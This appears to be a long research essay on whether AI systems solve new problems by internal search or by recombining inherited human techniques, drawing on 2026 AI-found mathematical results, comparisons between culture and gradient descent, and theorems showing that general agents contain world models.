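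Erdős got more unit-distance pairs from the grid by rescaling it. A knight in the middle of a chessboard can reach eight squares, all at a distance of √5. If we shrink the grid until a knight's move has length 1, most points have eight neighbours at unit distance, which makes about 4*n* pairs. Some longer distances give more pairs, since most points in a large grid have 16 neighbours at a distance of √65 and 32 at √1105. But longer distances need a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, from 1984, was much higher, roughly *n* to the power 4/3.

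In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof works. Points on Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system, some ordinary primes split into smaller factors; 5, for example, is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The more such factors there are to combine, the more neighbours a point can have at the same distance. Erdős got more factors by using more primes within this one number system, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number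 systems, where each prime splits into more factors.

These larger systems have more dimensions. In *f* dimensions, the proof uses at most *A*^*f* points and gets at least about *B*^*f* pairs, with *B* larger than *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the number of pairs would be the number of points raised to the power log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02. This exponent doesn't depend on *f*, so it stays above 1 however many points there are. The last step flattens the points onto the plane, and a property of the number systems preserves the unit distances.

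Most of the needed mathematics was already in the literature. Number theorists had infinite towers of suitable number systems from work by Golod and Shafarevich, and had used them to build codes and sphere packings. But combining them with Erdős's grid was not an obvious step. Sawin calculated that any single larger number system only gives Erdős's bound again, so trying one gives no reason to expect that a growing sequence would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of increasing the size but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

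OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition using Codex, another OpenAI system. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) credits one OpenAI researcher with running the model and two others with verifying the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later presented a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean proof assumes two earlier published results.

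Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, examined the model's written reasoning. Most of it was an attempt to construct a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

### Three points that land together

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then no two points, however far apart, land in the same place, and another polynomial map can undo the first. The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable.

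On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Alpöge found it using the company's model Fable 5. The counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The two-variable case remains open.

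The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), points out that the map is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Its formulas have degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Three general polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

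Tao also gives a more geometric explanation. We can write the cubic (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)(*z* − 3) as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor we take out, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if we change one of these pairs only slightly, the root of its linear factor stays apart from the other two roots, so we can still tell which root is which. The map is therefore reversible near each of these pairs but not overall. The explanation also needs a set of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one exists but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

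Multiplying polynomials and comparing their roots are old techniques, so this result too seems to rest on inherited ideas. But mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, and Fable may have found the map another way. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. This doesn't show how many constructions Fable tried or how much guidance it had. Ramos and colleagues checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement.

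### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the *n* variables meets them all. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record in August 2026 was a randomized method that takes about 1.307^*n* steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least *c*^*n* steps for some fixed *c* above 1, which would limit how far such improvements can go.

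*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis. For any base above 1, even 1.0001, its algorithm takes fewer steps than that base to the power *n* once *n* is large enough. The algorithm also counts the assignments that work, which is a harder problem, and it uses no randomness.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (very roughly ten million words) and no human input. Those tokens could be one long line of reasoning or many separate attempts. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean. The paper's 92 references include work on tensor networks, counting problems and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This suggests that the result combines ideas from several fields, though the references don't show how the model found it.

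OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result advances what mathematicians know about 3-SAT but won't help anyone solve a practical problem faster.

### Were these the easy ones?

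W. T. Gowers, another contributor to the *Remarks*, first misheard the unit distance result as a proof of Erdős's conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

The later results don't fit this explanation well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6, or 21%, are counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved in the few months before December, some by AI systems alone and some by people with heavy AI assistance. For example, Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

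Another possibility is that AI systems solve the problems for which existing tools happen to be enough. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 372 results, most of them full solutions, came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. Each took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

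With a list that long, nobody has to know in advance which problems can be solved. Daniel Litt, also writing in the *Remarks*, contrasts this broad search with how a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. But selection can't explain everything, because the solved problems include some of the most famous in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and many people who knew the existing tools have usually tried and failed to solve famous problems.

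### New results from old tools

These results refute the strong claim that a system that inherits human know-how can only reproduce solutions people already have. The weaker claim that it can only recombine tools people already have fits the unit distance proof quite well. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

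Recombination may be how people invent most things too. James Watt inherited nearly all of his steam engine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his is to replace a geometric object with a related one from another field. That trick, and two papers that used it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Reusing a trick in an unexpected place should count as invention for a model if it does for Sauer.

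Recombination still requires someone or something to choose what to combine. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of *k* bits can try all 2^*k* possibilities, which is about a million for 20 bits and about a trillion for 40. The length of the hints therefore measures how much of the work must be done by search rather than from knowledge.

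For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guessed that the full series of hints was fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of *distinct* distances, would have needed a much longer series. By this measure, people who inherit more know-how have less to search for, because an expert needs no hint for an idea she already knows.

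This may explain why nobody found the construction earlier. Thomas Bloom says a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were promising, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI's proof could have found a counterexample themselves with similar effort, but had no particular reason to try. Perhaps the model's advantage was that it had all the inherited knowledge in one place and could persist in applying it.

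### Where was the search?

Much of the search was external. The models wrote out ideas and dropped many of them, and developers ran the models on long lists of problems. A proof checker can also be part of the search if a model uses it to reject faulty steps, but the check in *Beyond the Library* came after the discovery, so it only verified the result.

A rough calculation shows how far written search can go. Suppose a proof needs five ideas in turn, and only one in a thousand of the model's suggestions is right. If the model can tell from its written work when it has found each idea, it needs about 5,000 suggestions. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens, less than Anthropic's model used for 3-SAT. If it can't recognise any of the ideas until all five are in place, there are 10¹⁵ combinations to search.

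So external search could explain a lot, provided the model is good at judging unfinished work. It might judge this by calculating on the page, by using a learned sense of what looks promising, or by comparing possible continuations internally. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step.

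These systems searched, at least in the text they wrote, so their results don't support the idea that a network without internal search could keep up with a searcher on new problems. The results also don't show that the networks searched internally.

Evidence from inside the models could distinguish these possibilities. While reasoning about unit distances, the model wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." (Number fields are the larger number systems that the proof uses.) Researchers could examine the activations just before that sentence for traces of rival constructions and predictions of how each would turn out. They could then alter one of the predictions, for example to represent number fields as a dead end. If the model then turned to a rival, and representing that rival as a dead end made the model more likely to choose number fields, that would be good evidence of internal comparison.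 If the choice depended only on the association between grids and number fields, the model was probably recalling a likely next idea.

Another test would remove the failed attempts from the model's written work and let the model continue. If it no longer reached the crucial idea, it had been relying on its written search. If it still did, the idea came from recall or from work inside the network, and the first test could help tell which. Researchers would need a model trained before anyone published the proof, since a newer one could remember it.

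Outside researchers can't run these tests on the models behind the unit distance and 3-SAT results, because both models are internal. OpenAI has published an abridged chain of thought for the unit distance proof. According to Leech and colleagues, it has published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Even complete transcripts would show only the part of the search that the models wrote down.

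## Where the comparison between people and trained networks fails

Outside researchers can't look inside the models behind the unit distance and 3-SAT results, so the objection from culture still relies heavily on the example of people. How much we can learn about networks from people depends on which part of human history we match with which part of training. There are two ways to match them, and they are easy to confuse.

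### Culture as the training or as the data

We can compare cultural evolution to gradient descent, because both keep changes that work, even if nobody understands why. Or we can compare culture to the training data. In that case, a network that learns from human text resembles a child who grows up among skilled people, and gradient descent corresponds to the learning in the child's brain.

| | Searcher | Record | Performer |
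|---|---|---|---|
| **Culture as gradient descent:** people | a population that varies and copies techniques | the techniques in use | a person using one |
| **Culture as gradient descent:** network | gradient descent | the weights | the network as it runs |
| **Culture as training data:** people | earlier generations | what they said, wrote and made | a person who learned from it |
| **Culture as training data:** network | the people who wrote the text | the text | the trained network |

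In the gradient-descent comparison, the weights correspond to a technique, and running the network corresponds to using it. But a running network has only its weights and its input, whereas a person using a technique also has a whole brain to use. In the training-data comparison, the network corresponds to the whole person.

Evidence for one comparison may not support the other. The sorting experiment, in which a population kept a good procedure by choosing successful teachers, and the Sokoban agent, which learned from reward alone, both fit the gradient-descent comparison. But the objection's claim that networks trained on human work are in a similar position to people relies on the training-data comparison, which doesn't fit the Sokoban agent at all. Someone who argues that populations can improve techniques without understanding them, and concludes that a language model only repeats what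 the people who wrote its training data found, has switched from the gradient-descent comparison to the training-data comparison.

### Every apprentice has a brain

Everyone who inherits a technique can also plan, and no experiment can remove that ability to test whether the technique still works without it. If a baker makes a familiar loaf without comparing plans, this shows that she didn't need to plan that loaf, but not that someone unable to plan could have become a baker. She may have needed to plan while she was learning, or when her oven broke.

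Occasional planning is easy to miss. If the baker has to plan on one day in 200, a researcher who watches her for 100 days has a 61% chance of never seeing her plan. But a baker who couldn't plan at all would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 days without facing a day she couldn't handle.

People are therefore not a clear example of competence without search. Researchers could test for it more closely by having people count backwards in sevens while using a technique they had been taught, which would leave them little working memory for planning. If they performed as well as they did without counting, that would be good evidence that using the technique took no planning. But they would still have learned it with their full abilities, so researchers would also need to have them count during the lessons.

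A network starts training without a planner, so if it has one at the end, training produced it. Researchers can also look for the planner, disable it and run the same task again, which nobody can do with a person. If someone looked inside the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates and found no look-ahead, it could be a clearer example than any person of a hard task done without internal search.

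The human case can mislead us about whether a skilled network needs or contains a planner. We may conclude that a technique needs no planner because a person using it isn't planning at the time, even though they still can. We may also expect every skilled network to contain a planner because every skilled person has one.

### More reading and less practice

Someone who read 50 pages a day for 60 years would read about 330 million words. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, or thousands of such lifetimes of reading. This difference strengthens the objection, because a larger stock of techniques leaves fewer gaps.

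People have far more experience with physical materials than trained networks do. A potter handles clay for years, and she never writes down much of what she learns because she can show it to an apprentice. A network that has only read about pottery may have learned that a pot should be trimmed when the clay is "leather-hard", but it has never felt clay at that stage. It inherits a technique with gaps, which it can fill only by inference. Programming leaves fewer gaps because code is itself text and a model can practise by running it. The comparison with human apprentices therefore works better for programming than for pottery.

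An apprentice also usually learns from one or two masters, while a network learns from thousands of authors who disagree. Foster and colleagues found that long tasks are harder to copy from an inconsistent expert. If one cook salts the beans at the start and another at the end, a network that switches between their methods halfway through the recipe may salt the beans twice, so it has to keep track of whose method it is following.

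### What training changes

Culture changes which designs people copy, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself. When a bow shoots badly, people may stop copying the man who made it, and his design becomes rarer. His brain stays much the same, apart from anything he learns from the failure. When a network makes a bad prediction, gradient descent adjusts the weights that contributed to the error, including any that the network uses for planning.

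People can inherit only what someone manages to pass on, and even a procedure as simple as gnome sort was hard to copy. A technique that is too complicated to show or describe is lost when its inventor dies. But developers can copy a network's weights exactly, so training can preserve procedures that no person could teach. For example, the Sokoban agent's method of extending paths is spread over 59 grids of numbers, which is far too complicated for people to pass on. So the fact that people inherit simple routines is no reason to expect gradient descent to favour them.

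Culture also tends to select techniques as a whole. If a successful hunter paints his bow red, others may copy the paint. When a network learns to predict text, gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would have improved the prediction, so useless parts are less likely to be kept along with useful ones. This advantage is smaller when developers reward only the final answer, because training then makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including steps that didn't help.

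People and networks also get their objectives in different ways. A woman who learns to make bows already has purposes of her own, such as feeding her family, and she decides what to do with the bow. A network starts without purposes, so any objective it ends up with came from the same training that gave it its techniques. The fact that people can inherit harmless techniques therefore doesn't settle whether networks are safe, because that depends partly on what objective training produces.

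### How fast does culture accumulate?

When researchers call humans mesa-optimizers, they compare *genetic* evolution to gradient descent and the brain to the trained network. Some also use this older comparison to predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable in many areas and existing methods of aligning them fail. They point out that evolution produced brains, which then advanced far faster than evolution.

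Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Evolution slightly changes the species' genes, and the next generation has to learn everything again. Human culture let people keep part of what each generation had learned. Pope estimates how much difference this made as follows:

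- A brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.
- Genetic evolution makes one update per generation.
- A brain's update accumulates at least as much information as one of evolution's.
- One part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture.

Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

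Pope considers these assumptions conservative, but the last one is a guess, and the answer depends directly on it. If one part in ten million survived, culture would be only 120 times faster. Much of what a person learns, such as where she left her keys, is also useless to later generations. The estimate makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that culture can far outpace genes. It also doesn't measure how much people search, since a brain could use its updates for copying or for planning.

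Pope describes each generation as providing better "training data" for the next. One critic replied that other animals also pass on what they learn, for example when their young imitate them. The critic argued that such a useful ability should have evolved many times, so it would be odd if only humans had gained so much from it. The critic suggested that culture instead became a search of its own, in which techniques vary and compete across many brains. A small invention, perhaps in language, might have started this search without first increasing how much a brain could pass on. The critic concluded that we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

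Pope answered that other species already pass on as much as they can. A species that can pass on 20 skills has an advantage over one that passes on none, but after a thousand generations it still has 20, while the human stock of skills keeps growing. This is a good answer to the point about other animals, but it doesn't explain what allowed the human stock to start growing. Pope replied that the argument was never meant to explain this, and that many other conditions may have been necessary too.

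Pope and the critic disagree partly about which comparison to use. The human experiments include both kinds of case. Selection alone was enough with the shuffled sliders, but gnome sort also depended on learners who could reconstruct its rule.

Pope also considered AI systems that look for new training data to improve themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this closely resembles people creating material to teach their children. Pope thinks the similarity is moderate, and doesn't expect it to put as much unused learning to use as culture did in humans. If models write much of the next model's training data, networks will have something more like a culture, but they will increasingly inherit the results of other models' searches instead of people's.

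Since Pope wrote, developers have begun to train models on long written reasoning, which lets a model search extensively on each problem. Training can then make the model more likely to repeat a successful line of reasoning, whereas evolution could not pass a hunter's discoveries to her children through her genes. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, while each newborn brain has to start learning again.

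### One craft, many goals

A craft usually serves only a few goals. A cook who processes cassava wants it to be safe to eat. If she instead had to leave exactly half the cyanide in, she would need to know how much each step removes, and the inherited routine doesn't include that information. People ask a general-purpose AI agent for many different things, which limits how much it can do with fixed routines.

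In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent does well on enough goals with several steps, someone who knows only its choices can reconstruct a *world model* from them. A world model here is an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each next situation is.

Their method amounts to offering the agent bets. For example, an agent might fire pots in a kiln, where each pot has a 30% chance of cracking. Researchers tell it to press one of two buttons and then fire ten pots. It succeeds if it presses green and at most *r* pots crack, or if it presses red and more than *r* crack.

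When *r* is 2, the best choice is red, because there is a 62% chance that more than two pots will crack. When *r* is 3, the best choice is green, because there is a 65% chance that three or fewer will crack. The researchers see only which button the agent presses, but from its switch to green at 3 they can work out that each pot has between about a 26% and 35% chance of cracking. With more pots, they could narrow the range.

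A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. If the agent's chance of success can be up to 40% lower than the best possible, it might switch at 2 instead of 3. The theorem allows for this and limits the error to

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*P* is the true probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular next situation, and *P̂* is the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. *n* is the *depth* of the goals, the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to achieve in sequence, and must be greater than 1. δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

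With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is

- √(0.5 / 9) ≈ 0.24 at depth 11
- √(0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.07 at depth 101.

Longer goals can make up for an agent's unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) also gives an error of at most about 0.07 if its goals are 1,001 sub-goals deep. Success at long and varied tasks is therefore evidence that an agent has information about how its environment works, even if it often fails.

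The agent can still lack information about rare events. If *P* is 1%, the error limit at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 1.5 percentage points, so the reconstructed model might give the event a probability of zero.

The theorem requires the agent to keep its failure rate below δ on every goal up to the given depth, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet this requirement, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

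Most crafts don't satisfy the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem requires that the environment have a limited number of states and probabilities that never change, that the agent always see the whole situation, and that any situation be reachable from any other. But game animals move away, and a potter can't turn a cracked pot back into wet clay.

### Immediate goals and hidden situations

Agents that only pursue immediate goals don't need a world model. Suppose a potter wants the next pot to survive and can choose between two kiln settings. She needs to know which setting is safer, but she will make the same choice whether the pot's chances of survival are 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at goals it must reach in the next step, we can't use its choices to narrow down the probabilities at all.

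"Immediate" here describes the goal, not how the agent works towards it. A potter who responds only to the clay in front of her still has a multi-step goal if the pot must survive trimming, drying and firing.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that pressed red or green by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing could be learned from its choices. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 201 is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 under the original theorem.

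This brings the theorem closer to jobs like repairing an old house, where nobody can see inside the walls. But the goals in the proof are peculiar. After its first move, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make the required number of attempts, so it only has to know which bet is better. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true situation, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities.

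### Specialists

The theorem doesn't apply to someone who makes only one kind of bow for one purpose. Researchers can't reconstruct a world model from her choices unless they can give her different goals and see how her choices change. This fits the Hadza study, in which bow makers understood some parts of the bow but not others.

Real agents fall between this bow maker and an agent that can do anything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if goals can be arbitrarily long, an imperfect agent that chooses based only on its goal and the current situation will have a failure rate arbitrarily close to 100% on some of them. Small weaknesses add up over many steps, just as errors do in a long routine.

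They therefore examine one effect of one action at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that effect, the probability can be estimated quite precisely from its choices. With the same *P* and δ as before, the error at depth 11 is at most about 0.08, instead of 0.24. But to certify that the agent has the probability right, someone must already know the true value.

On this view, a specialist's competence guarantees only parts of a world model. If a bow maker can make strong or weak bows on request, her choices may reveal a lot about how wood bends but nothing about how it burns. A network that has learned a thousand crafts might have a thousand such parts and still lack what it needs for a job that none of those crafts covers.

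### Having a world model without searching it

The theorem rules out one version of the objection, in which a general agent has many recipes but no information about what its actions do. If the recipes cover enough different goals, together they contain that information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

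But an agent can have this information without using it to search. An astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a long enough tide table, although the table doesn't calculate anything. Similarly, the researchers, not the agent, run the procedure that reconstructs the world model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning.

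An agent could pass the whole test in this small environment by looking up stored answers, without ever comparing plans. With 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible effects, so a hundred bets about each would take 200,000 stored first moves. The agent would also need directions from each state to every other, which is fewer than 400 entries.

The agent could also calculate the answers. If each pot has a 30% chance of cracking and it fires ten, it can multiply 0.3 by 11 to get 3.3, round down to 3, and press green whenever *r* is at least 3. This method uses a world model but, like Gauss-Jordan elimination, it has nothing to search through.

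Neither method would work for every goal. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no agent could store an answer for each, and few goals have such a convenient formula. A general agent would have to work out many answers as it needed them, and searching over plans is one obvious way to do that. This is the compression argument again, and Vendrov's reply about limited computation still applies. The agent might instead use good approximate rules, or search in written reasoning.

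A world model also doesn't guarantee causal understanding. Suppose one kiln setting always produces both smoke and a red glaze. An agent can learn to produce red pots on request without knowing whether the smoke causes the colour. If someone then fits a chimney that removes the smoke, the agent won't know whether the same setting will still produce red pots. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

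The theorem also doesn't depend on where the agent got its information. A language model could have inherited most of its world model from what people wrote about kilns, wood and cassava. In that case, people did the searching, but the model has something more flexible than their recipes because, as Richens and colleagues note, an accurate world model can be used to find good actions for any well-defined objective. Even if the network never searches internally, a program could repeatedly use it to predict what would happen next, then compare plans for a goal that none of those writers had in mind.
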